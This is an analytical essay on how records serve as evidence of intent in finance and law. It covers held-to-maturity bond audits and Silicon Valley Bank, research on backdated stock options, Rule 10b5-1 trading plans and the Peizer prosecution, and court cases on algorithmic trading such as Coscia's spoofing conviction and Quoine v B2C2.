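Ability depends much less on anyone's honesty. Under paragraph 17, the auditor considers whether the company has the money, whether laws or contracts could stop it from holding the bonds, and whether any third parties it relies on have committed themselves. A bank that buys nine-year bonds with deposits its customers can withdraw tomorrow is relying on people who have made no such commitment. A bank with plenty of cash can keep its bonds but may still prefer to sell them, so ability does not prove intent. Whether a company passes also depends on which emergencies the auditor considers. FASB does not require companies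 to anticipate "extremely remote disaster scenarios", and gives a run on a bank as an example.

### Management's signed assurance

Near the end of an audit, managers sign a letter to the auditor confirming various matters, which may include their plans for the company's bonds. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, whose standards apply in many countries outside the US, says in ISA 580 that these written representations are necessary evidence but not sufficient on their own.

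One reason is that the letter comes from the people whose claims the auditor is checking, and a manager who secretly expects to sell can sign it as easily as one who doesn't. The letter is weaker still because it is written late. Under ISA 580, managers date it as close as practicable to the date of the auditor's report, which normally comes weeks or months after the year-end. By then they know what bond prices have done and which stated intention would produce the accounting result they need. The letter declares what managers intend about future sales, but it is an after-the-fact explanation of what the company intended when it bought the bonds.

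A signed statement of intent still has some use, because a refusal to sign would alarm any auditor and a false statement can be held against its signatory later. ISA 580 directs the auditor to test the intention itself against much the same evidence as the PCAOB does: history, reasons and ability, along with anything found during the audit that conflicts with the stated plan.

### What one sale does to the rest

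Suppose the bank owns a hundred of the bonds that have fallen to 85 and sells ten because it needs cash, losing 150. Under ASC 320, the sale also "taints" its declared intent for the other ninety, because the bank made the same declaration about all of them. If the sale materially contradicts that intent, or if such sales form a pattern, the bank must reclassify the remaining bonds as available for sale. Their value on the balance sheet falls from 9,000 to 7,650, and equity falls by another 1,350.

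The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, confirms in its *Bank Accounting Advisory Series* (2025) that selling bonds taints the whole portfolio even if the bank needed the cash. The bank also can't put newly bought bonds in the held-to-maturity category until it regains credibility, which SEC staff have suggested should take two years. According to EY, SEC staff do not let companies limit the damage by treating, say, government and corporate bonds as separate portfolios. FASB once considered letting companies sell a small percentage without penalty, but decided that this would contradict the reason for using amortised cost.

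Exceptions cover events that change the reasons for holding a bond, such as a serious decline in the issuer's creditworthiness, the loss of a tax exemption or a major merger. A company may also sell within about three months of maturity, when interest rates hardly affect the bond's price. Another exception covers events that are isolated, nonrecurring and unusual for the company, and that it could not reasonably have anticipated. The OCC accepts that a bank hit by a major hurricane might qualify.

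The penalty makes the declaration more believable, since a bank that expects to need the money has a reason to avoid the category. But the penalty is weaker when the bonds have gained value. If they had risen to 110, selling ten would force the bank to revalue the other ninety upwards, adding 900 to its equity. Its only real punishment would be losing the use of the category for a while. In one case, the OCC's Ombudsman upheld the reclassification of a bank's portfolio after the bank had sold bonds early for profit or a better yield.

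In the FDIC's earlier *Decision of the Supervision Appeals Review Committee* (2024), a bank facing the full penalty tried to rely on the exception for unforeseeable events. In March 2022 it moved $261.6 million of bonds out of held to maturity and sold nearly all of them within weeks. It later argued that it had been facing a bank run. The examiners answered that there was no mention of a run in its records from the time, in the notes to its audited accounts, or in a January 2023 letter in which its external auditor explained the sale. Although that auditor supported the use of the exception, the committee upheld the penalty.

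The record was useful because the bank had written down its reasons before it needed the exception. The committee did not question the decision to sell, which a new management team made after replacing the one that had run the bank for nearly 50 years. The committee conceded that bank runs now happen faster, and that discouraging a bank from selling before a run begins may be a problem.

### Business models in place of intentions

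Outside the US, many companies follow the standards of the International Accounting Standards Board. Its old standard, IAS 39, had a held-to-maturity category much like FASB's, with the ban written into the rule. With a few exceptions, a company that sold more than an insignificant amount early could not use the category for the rest of that financial year or the next two.

IFRS 9, which became mandatory for most companies in 2018, dropped the category and the ban. A company now uses amortised cost if the bond's contractual payments are only principal and interest and the company manages it within a business model of holding assets to collect those payments. The business model test applies to groups of assets managed together and does not depend on what managers intend for any one bond. Auditors look at how the company measures the group's performance, how it pays the managers responsible,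 and how often, how much and why it has sold in the past.

This moves the evidence from what a company declares to what it does, and a manager can't easily invent a pay scheme or years of internal reports after prices fall. An unexpected sale no longer forces the company to reclassify its remaining bonds, though it must take the sale into account when it classifies new ones. The drawback is that a careless or insincere declaration now carries less risk. IFRS 9 is also no stricter about emergencies, since its guidance allows amortised cost for bonds that a bank expects to sell only under severe stress, such as a run on its deposits.

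### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, held most of its bonds in the held-to-maturity category when US interest rates rose sharply in 2022. According to its parent's annual report, these bonds were on the balance sheet at an amortised cost of $91.3 billion at the end of that year, but their market value was $76.2 billion. The unrealised loss had grown from about $1 billion a year earlier to $15.2 billion, almost as much as the group's entire equity of about $16 billion.

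On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion. According to the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of the failure, depositors withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March, and the bank expected requests for another $100 billion on 10 March, when regulators closed it.

The bonds the bank sold came from the available-for-sale category. As far as the accounts show, it kept to its stated intention for the other $91 billion until it failed, so an auditor would have found no conflict between that intention and what the bank did. The bank may have been entirely sincere, but selling would have been ruinous whether or not it was. Even a modest sale could have forced it to recognize the whole loss, $15.2 billion before tax, in its reported equity.

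Its ability to hold the bonds was much more doubtful. Over 90% of its deposits exceeded the insurance limit, and many of the depositors were technology firms that heard the same news at the same time. The Federal Reserve found that the bank had repeatedly failed its own internal liquidity stress tests in 2022. Those results were written evidence, from before the run, that the bank might be unable to keep its bonds in the scenario it tested. One could argue that a run is the kind of remote disaster FASB lets companies ignore, but the bank had thought this scenario worth modelling. An auditor applying paragraph 17 could reasonably give the test results more weight than any statement of intent.

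A bank can also raise cash without selling its held-to-maturity bonds, because the rules let it pledge them as collateral for a loan. The Federal Reserve criticised Silicon Valley Bank for being poorly prepared to borrow this way. An auditor testing the bank's ability to hold the bonds would therefore have needed to know how much it could borrow within a day, which the classification does not show.

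### The proposed change on hedging

The intent test and the sale penalty still apply in the US, and EY's August 2026 guide sets out both. The Texas Bankers Association's *OCC updates 2026 Bank Accounting Advisory Series* (2026) mentions updates on purchased loans, government grants and software, but none on held-to-maturity bonds.

A company can't currently use hedge accounting for the interest-rate risk on held-to-maturity bonds, on the theory that someone who will keep a bond to maturity need not care about its price. On 17 June 2026, FASB proposed lifting this ban (Deloitte, *FASB Proposes Limited Improvements to Hedge Accounting Guidance*, 2026). It took comments until 17 August (KPMG, *FASB proposes targeted improvements to hedge accounting*, 2026).

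The old theory leaves out the cost of funding the bond. The bank in the example could sincerely plan to keep its bond for nine years and still want a swap that pays out when rates rise, because its depositors will then demand more interest. If it designated the swap as a hedge of the bond's value, it would report the swap's gain of about 15 and write the bond down to about 85. Its equity would stay near 10, this time because the swap had covered the loss.

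## Backdated stock options and prearranged trading plans

The date on a stock option grant fixes the price an executive will pay for the company's shares, and the date on a prearranged trading plan can protect the executive from a charge of insider trading. Many companies wrote false dates on their option grants, which made those records worthless as evidence. A trading plan can fail as evidence even when its date is correct, because the executive may already have had inside information when he signed it, or may be able to cancel it later if it no longer suits him.

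### How a grant date sets a price

A stock option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the exercise price. US companies have usually set this price at the share's market price on the day of the grant, so an executive receiving options wants the market price that day to be as low as possible.

Suppose a board decides on 30 June to give its chief executive 100,000 options. The share trades at $30 that day, but on 23 April it closed at $22, its lowest price of the quarter. If the company dates the grant 30 June, the chief executive can buy at $30 and gains only if the price rises. If it dates the grant 23 April instead, he can buy at $22 and starts $800,000 ahead. If he exercises the options when the share reaches $40, he will make $1.8 million instead of $1 million.

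The board could have openly granted options at $22 on 30 June. Lie (2004), in *On the timing of CEO stock option awards*, gives several reasons why boards avoided this, including shareholders' dislike of discounted options and the need to charge the discount against earnings. Under the accounting rules of the time, an option granted at the market price required no expense, while the openly discounted grant would have required an expense of $800,000. The company could also lose a tax deduction, because it could deduct a top executive's pay above $1 million a year only if the pay depended on performance. A false date gave the chief executive the discount while the company reported a grant at the market price.

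Some companies backdated options routinely. In 2003 the SEC alleged that the administrator of the option plan at Peregrine Systems, a software company, looked back over the period between quarterly board meetings and chose the day with the lowest share price as the grant date. According to the SEC, this understated the company's expenses by about $90 million. At Mercury Interactive, another software company, investigators identified 49 backdated grants between 1996 and 2002.

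### Finding false dates in share prices

Before August 2002, outsiders could rarely check the date of an option grant, because companies reported the year's grants months later and did not have to give their dates. Lie, a finance professor at the University of Iowa, inferred each grant date from the option's expiration date, then looked for a nearby day whose closing price matched the exercise price. He found a match for 5,977 grants to chief executives of large companies between 1992 and 2002. He could identify 1,668 of these as unscheduled, meaning they did not fall within a week of the anniversary of the previous year's grant, so someone had been free to choose the day.

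He calculated abnormal returns around each grant, meaning the part of a share's price change that a standard model does not predict from movements in the wider market. The average abnormal return was -3% over the 30 trading days before an unscheduled grant, with most of the fall in the last ten days. It was 2% over the first ten days after the grant and almost another 2% over the next twenty. Abnormal returns around scheduled grants were only about 1% in each direction.

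Earlier researchers had seen some of these gains and credited executives with foresight. An executive who knows good results are coming can ask for his options a week before the announcement and get a favourable price with a correct date. This practice is now called spring-loading. Backdating produces the same dip and recovery in the average share price, so Lie could not tell from the pattern alone which of the two had occurred.

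Lie separated these explanations by looking at the part of each share's movement that the model predicted from the market. An executive may know his own company's next earnings figure, but he is unlikely to know whether the whole stock market will rise on Thursday. Someone who picks a past date from a price chart will tend to choose days when the market as a whole was low. Lie compared each grant date with five random dates for the same company, between one and six months before or after the grant. Unscheduled grants were more likely to fall just after poor market-driven returns and just before good ones, and the effect was especially strong in the two days on either side of the grant.

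Lie could not rule out that insiders had some ability to forecast the market over days, since other researchers had found that they could do so over long periods. The standard option plans he had seen also did not forbid dating a grant before the decision to make it. His method showed that some companies had probably chosen dates in hindsight, but not which ones, so nobody could use it to prove a case against a particular executive.

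### A two-day deadline

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made possible a much better test of Lie's explanation. From 29 August of that year, executives had to report an option grant to the SEC within two business days. Previously they could often wait until 45 days after the end of the company's financial year. If Lie was right about backdating, the dip and recovery in share prices around grant dates should have shrunk at once. If executives had instead been foreseeing price movements, they could have kept timing their grants as before.

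In *Does backdating explain the stock price pattern around executive stock option grants?*, Heron and Lie (2006) compared unscheduled grants at large companies before and after the deadline took effect. The earlier sample had 1,647 grants, starting in January 2000, and the later one had 1,578, ending in November 2004. The average abnormal return over the 30 trading days up to the grant was -5.6% in the earlier sample and -1.0% in the later one. Over the 30 days after the grant, it was 3.7% in the earlier sample and 1.0% in the later one. The reversal had been sharpest on the day after the grant, and the gain on that day was almost 80% smaller in the later sample.

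Public anger over Enron might have made executives more cautious in the same months, whatever the deadline. Heron and Lie therefore also divided the later grants, including those at smaller companies, by how quickly executives had filed them:

| Filed after the grant | Grants | Abnormal return, 30 days before | Abnormal return, 30 days after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 1 trading day | 670 | -0.4% | 0.3% |
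| 2 trading days | 1,857 | -1.2% | 1.9% |
| 3 trading days | 546 | -1.8% | 2.6% |
| More than 3 trading days | 663 | -3.1% | 7.3% |

The figures in the top row are statistically indistinguishable from zero. A general change in attitudes cannot easily explain the differences between the rows, because every grant in the table was made after the scandals.

Companies that file late may differ from punctual ones in other ways, but the timing of the price moves also points to backdating. When executives filed on the second day, the price was unusually low on the grant date and most of the rebound came the day after, while they could still choose the date. Among the latest filers, the rebound continued for weeks. Backdating doesn't explain why shares in the two-day group also rose by 0.26% on the third day, after the filing. Heron and Lie suggest that investors who had read about the grant were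 buying.

The reduction of almost 80% applies only to large companies. At smaller companies, shares still gained an average of 3.9% in the 30 days after a grant under the new rule, about as much as at large companies under the old rule. Heron and Lie had no earlier figures for smaller companies, so we can't tell how much the new rule changed the gains there. Share prices at smaller companies may vary more, which would make it more valuable to choose the grant date.

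### How many grants were manipulated

Average returns can't distinguish a few companies cheating a lot from many cheating a little. In *What Fraction of Stock Option Grants to Top Executives Have Been Backdated*, Heron and Lie (2009) estimated how common backdating was, using 39,888 grants at 7,774 companies between 1996 and 2005. For each grant, they subtracted the share's return in the 20 trading days up to the grant from its return in the 20 trading days after. If nobody chooses dates opportunistically, the difference should be negative about half the time.

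Suppose a fraction *p* of grants is manipulated and all of these show a positive difference. Half of the remaining grants will show a negative one, so the fraction of negative differences, *q*, equals (1 - *p*)/2, and *p* = 1 - 2*q*. In the data, about 43% of the differences were negative, which makes *p* roughly 14% (the exact estimate was 13.6%).

The rate was higher among unscheduled grants priced at the market, where executives could choose the date and had a reason to do so. Heron and Lie estimated that companies had manipulated 23.0% of these grants before the two-day filing deadline took effect, including 32.0% at technology companies and 20.1% elsewhere. Afterwards the estimate was 10.0% overall, 7.0% for grants filed on time and 19.9% for late ones. Over the whole decade, 29.2% of companies appeared to have manipulated at least one grant to a top executive.

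These figures include spring-loading and any habit of granting options after a fall in the share price. Both seem to have been minor, because the estimate for grants filed within one day was only 0.3%. The 20-day comparison understates backdating when executives could look back only two days, because it includes a lot of irrelevant price movement. For grants filed on the second day, Heron and Lie got 9.9% with the 20-day comparison and 11.8% with a two-day one.

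### Why an outside filing worked

Employees already signed and dated their option agreements before 2002, but nobody published them, and a company could prepare an agreement in June and date it April. An auditor who compared the agreement with the company's own list of grants would have found the same false date in both.

The SEC's record of when it received a filing is a trusted timestamp that needs no cryptography, because nobody can backdate it. Sen relies on this in a study of spring-loading. The record sets a latest possible date for the board's decision, though it does not prove the actual date. If the chief executive in the example reports his grant on 2 July and gives its date as 30 June, the company can have had at most two days of hindsight. To claim 23 April, he would have to file about nine weeks late, and anyone could see the gap.

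The deadline also reduced the profit from backdating. If a share's price moves randomly, typically by 3% a day, the lowest price in the past 60 trading days will be, on average, about 17% below today's. For someone who can go back only two days, the average discount is about 2%. On a $30 share, this reduces the gain from about $5 to about 60 cents, which may not be worth the risk of prosecution.

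Many executives missed the filing deadline at first. They filed 66% of grants on time in the last months of 2002 and 87% in 2005. Heron and Lie recommended setting the deadline at the day of the grant or the day after.

Filing quickly does not stop a company from choosing a real grant date for a bad reason. *Stock Option Grants*, a later study, finds that the abnormal returns investors could earn in the 30 days after an executive's grant fell from 6% before Sarbanes-Oxley to 2.4% after it, and to 1.2% after the SEC tightened its pay disclosure rules in 2006. Opportunistic timing continued for executives but not for directors. Some of the remaining gain could come from executives knowing what their company is about to announce, which is also the main difficulty with trading plans.

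### A plan written before the secret

An executive breaks US law if he sells shares while aware of important information that the public does not have. Companies pay executives largely in shares, and a chief executive nearly always knows something that investors don't, so this rule, strictly applied, could leave him few safe days to sell.

SEC Rule 10b5-1, adopted in 2000, gives a corporate insider a defence against a charge of insider trading if he arranged the trade before he learned the inside information. His plan can fix the number of shares, the price and the date, set a formula for them, or let someone else decide, provided he has no further influence. For example, he might tell his broker in February to sell 5,000 shares on the first trading day of every month from May. If he learns in June that the company's main product has failed a safety test, the July sale can still go ahead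 under the plan.

A prearranged trading plan records a decision to sell in advance. It is meant to prove that inside information did not cause the sale, and it can do so only if the executive made the decision before he had the information. The Justice Department's *Former CEO and Chairman of Florida-Based Publicly Traded Health Care Company Sentenced* states that an executive loses this defence if he had inside information when he entered into the plan, if he did not enter into it in good faith, or if the plan was part of a scheme to evade the rule.

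An executive would find it hard to backdate a plan because the broker has a copy, but the broker cannot certify what the executive knew on the day he signed it. The original rule also had no waiting period and no limit on the number of plans, and companies did not have to tell the public that a plan existed.

In *SEC Rule 10b5-1 and Insiders' Strategic Trade* (2009), Alan Jagolinzer tested whether executives with plans traded without inside information. He compared about 117,000 plan trades by some 3,400 executives with trades by colleagues at the same companies who traded without plans. An uninformed seller should do no better than the market on average. The plan users beat it by about 6% over six months, against about 2% for their colleagues. Plan users' sales tended to come after good performance and before bad. In a random sample of plans, Jagolinzer found that executives had adopted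 a substantial proportion shortly before bad news. They also tended to end selling plans early when the company was about to do better.

Some of this could be innocent, since a plan that sells only above a set price will sell after a rise. Jagolinzer checked whether prices were falling back after such rises and concluded that this did not explain his results.

In *Gaming the System*, David Larcker and colleagues (2021) used sale notices that gave each plan's adoption date to examine individual plans more closely. Their data covered more than 20,000 plans, used by about 10,000 executives between 2016 and 2020. About 14% of the plans began selling within 30 days of adoption, and 39% within 60 days. Roughly half of all the plans consisted of a single sale.

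Three kinds of sale tended to come before a fall in the share price relative to other companies in the industry: those that began soon after the plan was adopted, those under single-trade plans, and those that an executive both planned and made before the company announced its results for that quarter. Plans with a longer wait did not show this pattern. If plan users were merely better at judging when their shares were expensive, their advantage should not have depended so much on a wait of a few weeks. The figures fit better with executives having news that would soon be public.

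### Dropping the plans that would have lost money

An executive can also profit from a plan that he adopted without any inside information. Suppose he plans to sell 10,000 shares in three months, and the price is $50 when the day arrives. Shortly before that day, he learns the company's unpublished results. They are equally likely to be good, which will raise the price to $60 once they are public, or bad, which will lower it to $40.

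If he always follows the plan, he gets $50 a share. If he cancels it when the results are good and lets it run when they are bad, half the time he keeps shares worth $60 and half the time he sells at $50. He averages $55 a share, so he gains $50,000 from his inside information, even though every sale he makes complies with a plan he wrote before he had that information.

The SEC's staff had long held that cancelling a plan is not in itself a violation, since insider trading law applies to purchases and sales, and cancelling is neither. A cancellation could cast doubt on the executive's good faith, but an investigator first had to find out about it. An investigator who checked every sale against a plan would have found nothing wrong, because the evidence was in plans that had no sales.

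An executive had even more choice if he adopted several overlapping plans. He could set up one to sell shares in March and another to sell in June, then cancel the less favorable one once he learned what the company would announce in April. The remaining plan would look like a single commitment. As with the sealed predictions, an auditor who sees only the remaining plan cannot easily tell how many others there were.

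### The 2022 amendments

The SEC amended the rule in December 2022, and the main changes took effect on 27 February 2023.

| What the executive might do | Original rule | Since February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Sell soon after adopting a plan | No waiting period | Directors and officers wait 90 to 120 days |
| Adopt a plan while holding inside information | No signed statement required | Directors and officers certify in the plan that they have none |
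| Keep several plans running | No specific ban | Banned, with some exceptions |
| Use a plan for a single sale | No limit | One such plan in 12 months |
| Cancel a plan | Permitted, with no public notice | Still permitted, but the company discloses it for directors and officers |

A director or officer must wait 90 days or until two business days after the company reports its financial results for the quarter in which he adopted the plan, whichever is later, up to a maximum of 120 days. Most other employees must wait 30 days. A change to the amount, price or timing of the trades counts as a new plan, so the wait starts again. Executives must also act in good faith for as long as the plan runs, whereas the rule previously required good faith only when they entered into it.

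Unlike the filing deadline for options, the waiting period gives the news time to come out before the executive can sell, though it doesn't prove what he knew when he signed the plan. Most results for a quarter will be public by then, but information that stays secret longer, such as a slowly worsening relationship with a customer, may still be valuable on the first day he can trade.

The new disclosures make the record more complete. Every quarter, a company must report which directors and officers adopted or ended a plan, along with the plan's main terms except the price. An investigator can now compare cancelled plans with completed ones to see whether an executive tends to cancel before good news. The executive in the example can still make his $50,000, but his cancellation becomes public, and repeated cancellations would be hard to explain. The amendments also require companies to list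 options granted to senior executives shortly before important announcements, which makes spring-loading easier to spot.

Measuring the effect of these changes requires looking at more than plan trades. If executives with valuable information give up on plans because of the waiting period, returns on plan trades will look less suspicious even if those executives now profit elsewhere. Heron and Lie had less of this problem because the two-day deadline applied to option grants whether or not executives wanted it to.

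### Terren Peizer's two plans

Terren Peizer was the founder and chairman of Ontrak, which provided behavioural health services to members of health insurance plans. On 1 March 2021, Ontrak announced that it had lost its largest customer, and its share price fell by more than 46%. According to the SEC, Peizer's stake lost over $265 million in value that day. Ontrak now depended heavily on its next-largest customer.

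The SEC alleged that Peizer knew by the end of March that this customer was unhappy too. A senior doctor there had texted Ontrak's chief executive that it was "[s]truggling with Ontrak", and Peizer wrote on 31 March that he was "fixated on" the situation. Meanwhile, Ontrak was publicly describing the contract as a source of growth.

Peizer adopted his first trading plan in May. According to the Justice Department, he adopted the second on 13 August, about an hour after Ontrak's chief negotiator confirmed to him that the customer would probably leave. Both times he began selling on the next trading day. Ontrak announced on 19 August that it had lost the customer, and its shares fell by more than 44%. By then Peizer had sold over $20 million of stock, and prosecutors calculated that he had avoided losses of about $12.5 million.

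The published accounts of the case mention no dispute over the dates on the plans. A genuine date helped the prosecutors, who could compare it with the messages and calls that showed what Peizer knew. If he had been able to backdate the August plan to February, that comparison would have favoured him.

His lawyers argued that he could not have committed insider trading, because he had disclosed the plans to Ontrak and its managers had approved them before he traded. Troutman (2025) reports that the insider-trading compliance officer was among those who approved. This authorisation record is good evidence that he did not hide his plans from the company, but weak evidence of whether he met the rule's main condition. Ontrak's own policy protected only plans that an insider set up when he had no inside information, and an officer's approval could not change whether he had any.

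Peizer had also refused to wait before selling, despite warnings from two brokers, a senior Ontrak executive and attorneys. A person who only wants to diversify his savings loses little, on average, by waiting a month, while someone who expects bad news within days could lose the whole benefit of selling. His refusal was therefore evidence about his purpose, though an impatient seller with no inside information might also have refused.

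In June 2024 a jury convicted him of one count of securities fraud and two of insider trading, in the first US insider trading prosecution based only on Rule 10b5-1 plans. A year later, the judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison, fined him about $5.2 million and ordered him to forfeit $12.7 million. He appealed the same day. His lawyers argued that the jury had not received key instructions on intent, according to the Daily Journal's *Ontrak CEO cites flawed jury instructions, seeks reversal* (2025).

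Dunshee (2026), in *Rule 10b5-1 Plans*, thinks such a case is unlikely to recur now that directors and officers have to wait 90 days. This is clearly right about the August plan, because the current rule would have kept Peizer from selling until 11 November, long after the price had fallen. But the wait alone might not have stopped him from selling under the May plan. If he had adopted that plan by 20 May, he could have started selling before the announcement on 19 August, as long as Ontrak had published its second-quarter results in time. He would have had fewer days to sell, and he would have had to sign a statement that he knew no important inside information.

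In January 2026, President Trump gave Peizer a full pardon, which did not cover any fines or restitution he had already paid (*Executive Grant of Clemency*, 2026). On 25 March, the trial judge dismissed the judgment and cancelled the forfeiture, according to his lawyers at King & Spalding (2026). On 7 August, the SEC announced that it had agreed with Peizer to dismiss its civil lawsuit permanently, and said that the decision did not necessarily reflect its position in any other case. The appeal seems to have ended without a ruling, so it is still unsettled what a jury must be told about intent when an executive relies on a trading plan.

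## Trading programs as evidence of intent in court

A trading program carries out its instructions itself, often thousands of times a day, and nobody reviews the individual orders. An executive's trading plan, by contrast, can be cancelled before a broker acts on it. Someone has to write the program's instructions before the first order, so the code is a pre-commitment record of the rule behind every trade. Unlike a hedge document, the code also causes the trades. But it usually doesn't include the reason for the rule, so courts have had to look for that elsewhere.

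### Orders placed to be cancelled

In 2010 the US Congress banned spoofing in futures markets, defining spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Traders often cancel orders legally, so the offence depends on what the trader intended when placing the order. A jury convicted Michael Coscia in 2015. According to Cleary Gottlieb (2017), he was the first trader convicted under the ban, and his appeal gave a federal appeals court its first chance to interpret the ban.

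The Seventh Circuit's *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017) describes how Coscia traded for about ten weeks from August 2011. In one round of copper trading, his program offered five contracts for sale at 32755, slightly above the market price. It then placed large buy orders at 32740, 32745 and 32750. These made demand look strong, and he sold his five contracts at 32755. The program then did the reverse, placing an order to buy five contracts at 32750, followed by sell orders for 184 contracts at 32770 and 32765. The price fell, he bought his five contracts, and the program cancelled the large orders.

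The round took about two-thirds of a second. Coscia gained one tick, the smallest possible price movement, on each of five contracts. A tick on a copper contract is worth $12.50, so he made $62.50. He repeated the process tens of thousands of times, placing over 450,000 large orders and earning $1.4 million.

Jeremiah Park, who designed the two programs for Coscia, testified at the trial that Coscia had asked for something that would act "[l]ike a decoy" and "pump" the market. Park took this to mean that Coscia wanted other traders' algorithms to react. He also explained that the programs canceled the large orders after a set time, usually measured in milliseconds, or when part of the large orders had traded, or when the small order had traded completely.

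### What the cancellation rules proved

Coscia argued that his orders were real because anyone could trade against them while they were open, and that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders. If that figure is right, his cancellation rate alone was weak evidence, because an honest trader's would be nearly as high. In an earlier case, another federal court had refused to infer from cancelled orders that a trader had never meant to execute them. The Seventh Circuit distinguished that case partly because Coscia had commissioned a program specifically to create a false impression of the market.

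Honest traders also use orders that cancel automatically. A "fill-or-kill" order, for example, cancels itself if it cannot trade in full immediately. Coscia's programs did almost the opposite, cancelling his large orders once they began to trade. This rule alone might have had an innocent purpose, since a market maker may withdraw its remaining orders after a partial trade for fear that the other side is better informed. Coscia said at trial that there was "less risk there". But his small orders had no such rule, and when regulators had asked him earlier about the difference, he answered, "That's just how it was programmed." Fear of a better-informed buyer also does not explain why he would stop wanting to sell 184 contracts once he had bought five.

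Records from the two exchanges he used showed that the programs had worked as Park described:

| Share of Coscia's orders that traded | Small orders | Large orders |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago Mercantile Exchange | 35.61% | 0.08% |
| Intercontinental Exchange | about 52% | 0.5% |

Only 0.57% of his large orders stayed open for more than a second, compared with 65% of other high-frequency traders' large orders. A compliance director at the Intercontinental Exchange testified that traders normally placed orders of roughly the same size, with a single cancellation rate.

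Park described his instructions from memory about four years after the trading, so his account alone would have had the usual weaknesses of a later explanation. But the cancellation rules suited decoy orders much better than a serious attempt to trade, and the exchanges' records matched the rules. The appeals court held that a rational jury could easily have found intent from all this evidence together, although no single item necessarily proved it. The court upheld the conviction and the three-year prison sentence.

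### Ether at 250 times the market price

It was hard to find an innocent explanation for the rules in Coscia's programs. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), however, the Singapore Court of Appeal considered a rule that either an honest programmer or an opportunist could have written.

B2C2, an English company, traded on a cryptocurrency exchange run by Quoine in Singapore. Maxime Boonen, a director of B2C2, had designed its trading software almost alone. The software calculated its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. If there were too few orders, it could not calculate a price and would stop working, so Boonen gave it a fallback, which he called a "deep price". For sales of ether, the fallback was 10 bitcoin per unit, compared with a market price of about 0.04 bitcoin in April 2017.

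On 13 April Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program it used to place its own orders. The program could no longer read prices from other exchanges and stopped placing new orders for ether. Quoine made about 98% of the market-making trades on its exchange, so the list of available orders gradually emptied. Someone had disabled the relevant alert, and Quoine did not notice.

Late on 19 April, the exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether no longer had enough collateral. It bought ether for them at the best price available, which was soon B2C2's fallback price. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin in 13 trades. At the market rate, it would have received about 12 bitcoin. One of the two customers had only about 13.5 bitcoin in its account.

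Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, because Quoine's own terms made completed trades irreversible.

### The programmer's state of mind

Quoine's main defence was that the customers had bought by mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew of the mistake. If the other party did not know but ought to have known, a court can set the contract aside only if that party also behaved unconscionably. Nobody at B2C2 knew that the contracts were being made. Two commentators cited by the court pointed out that the rule, read literally, would make anyone who traded by algorithm immune from the defence, which they thought could not be right.

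Four of the five judges addressed this by examining what Boonen knew. B2C2's software was deterministic, so it always produced the same output from the same input and did only what he had programmed it to do. The majority therefore asked whether he had written the fallback price when he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept it, and whether he was trying to take advantage of such a mistake. They did not require him to have foreseen the exact failure.

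The majority considered what Boonen knew from the time he wrote the program until the contracts were made. A programmer might learn of a fault later and leave the program running to profit from it. If Boonen had noticed on 17 April that Quoine's order list was emptying, and had done nothing, an innocent reason for choosing the price in 2016 would not necessarily have protected him. The SEC addresses a similar problem by requiring executives to act in good faith for as long as a trading plan runs.

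Boonen had changed his software on 13 April, the day Quoine's problem began. The trial judge accepted that this was a coincidence and that Boonen learned of the problem only after the trades. He also accepted that Boonen chose the fallback price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 in unexpected conditions, and that he did not think there was a real possibility of anyone paying it. The judge found the choice opportunistic but not sinister. The majority agreed, and also held that the customers had been mistaken about whether the exchange would work properly, which was not a term of their contracts with B2C2. The trades therefore stood.

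The code proved that Boonen had fixed the price of 10 in advance, but did little to show why. A cautious programmer and someone hoping to profit from another trader's breakdown would both want a fallback price so far from the market that they couldn't lose money on it. Boonen had lowered the price twice, from "a very high number" to 50 and then to 10, to avoid triggering the exchange's limits. The trial judge treated this as evidence that Boonen didn't think trades could happen only near the market price. But someone who hoped to catch a desperate buyer would also have avoided those limits. The finding about Boonen's purpose therefore depended heavily on his own testimony, which the judge believed. A dated note in the code explaining the number would have been stronger evidence.

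### Lord Mance's dissent

Lord Mance agreed with the majority on most points, including that the contracts were not void for mistake under the common law. But he would have allowed Quoine to cancel them under the more flexible rules of equity. He thought the majority's question about Boonen was almost impossible to answer in Quoine's favour, because Quoine would have to prove either that Boonen had foreseen these particular trades or that no trade at his fallback price could ever happen without a mistake.

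Lord Mance argued that in a dispute over a contract made by people, a court would consider the state of the market when they made it. He saw no reason to ignore the market just because computers had done the trading. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", he wrote. His test was whether any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have had to conclude that the trades resulted from a fundamental error.

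He relied on an email that Boonen sent to Quoine at 6.15 the next morning, with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". The majority had set it aside because Boonen wrote it after the trades, and added that a man who had planned to exploit a breakdown would hardly have reacted this way. The email is evidence both that Boonen had not planned the episode and that the trades were obviously a mistake to anyone who looked at them.

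Lord Mance's test concerns market conditions at the time of the trades, so it does not depend on hindsight. A trader could have checked those conditions then, since B2C2 was connected to 15 exchanges. The majority had a better objection than hindsight, which was that both sides had chosen to let programs make contracts for them without reserving a right to review the results, and a court should not give them that right afterwards. Lord Mance replied that the law still helps parties who could have written terms to deal with mistakes but did not. He would also have considered any harm to B2C2 or third parties from reversing the trades, but none had been suggested.

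His approach seems fairer to the two customers, though it provides less certainty. It also does not depend on what the programmer was thinking, so a court could use it even if nobody had chosen the price.

### When nobody wrote the rule

The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to develop further for a computer that "could therefore be said to have a mind of its own". The majority reasoned about deterministic programs, but determinism is not quite the property that matters, because a neural network can also produce the same output every time from the same input. Its developers choose the training data, the objective and the training method, but nobody writes the resulting rule, which training produces by adjusting a very large number of values. A saved copy of the network is as exact a record as Boonen's code, but a judge cannot look through it for a fallback price, and its developers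 may be unable to explain its outputs.

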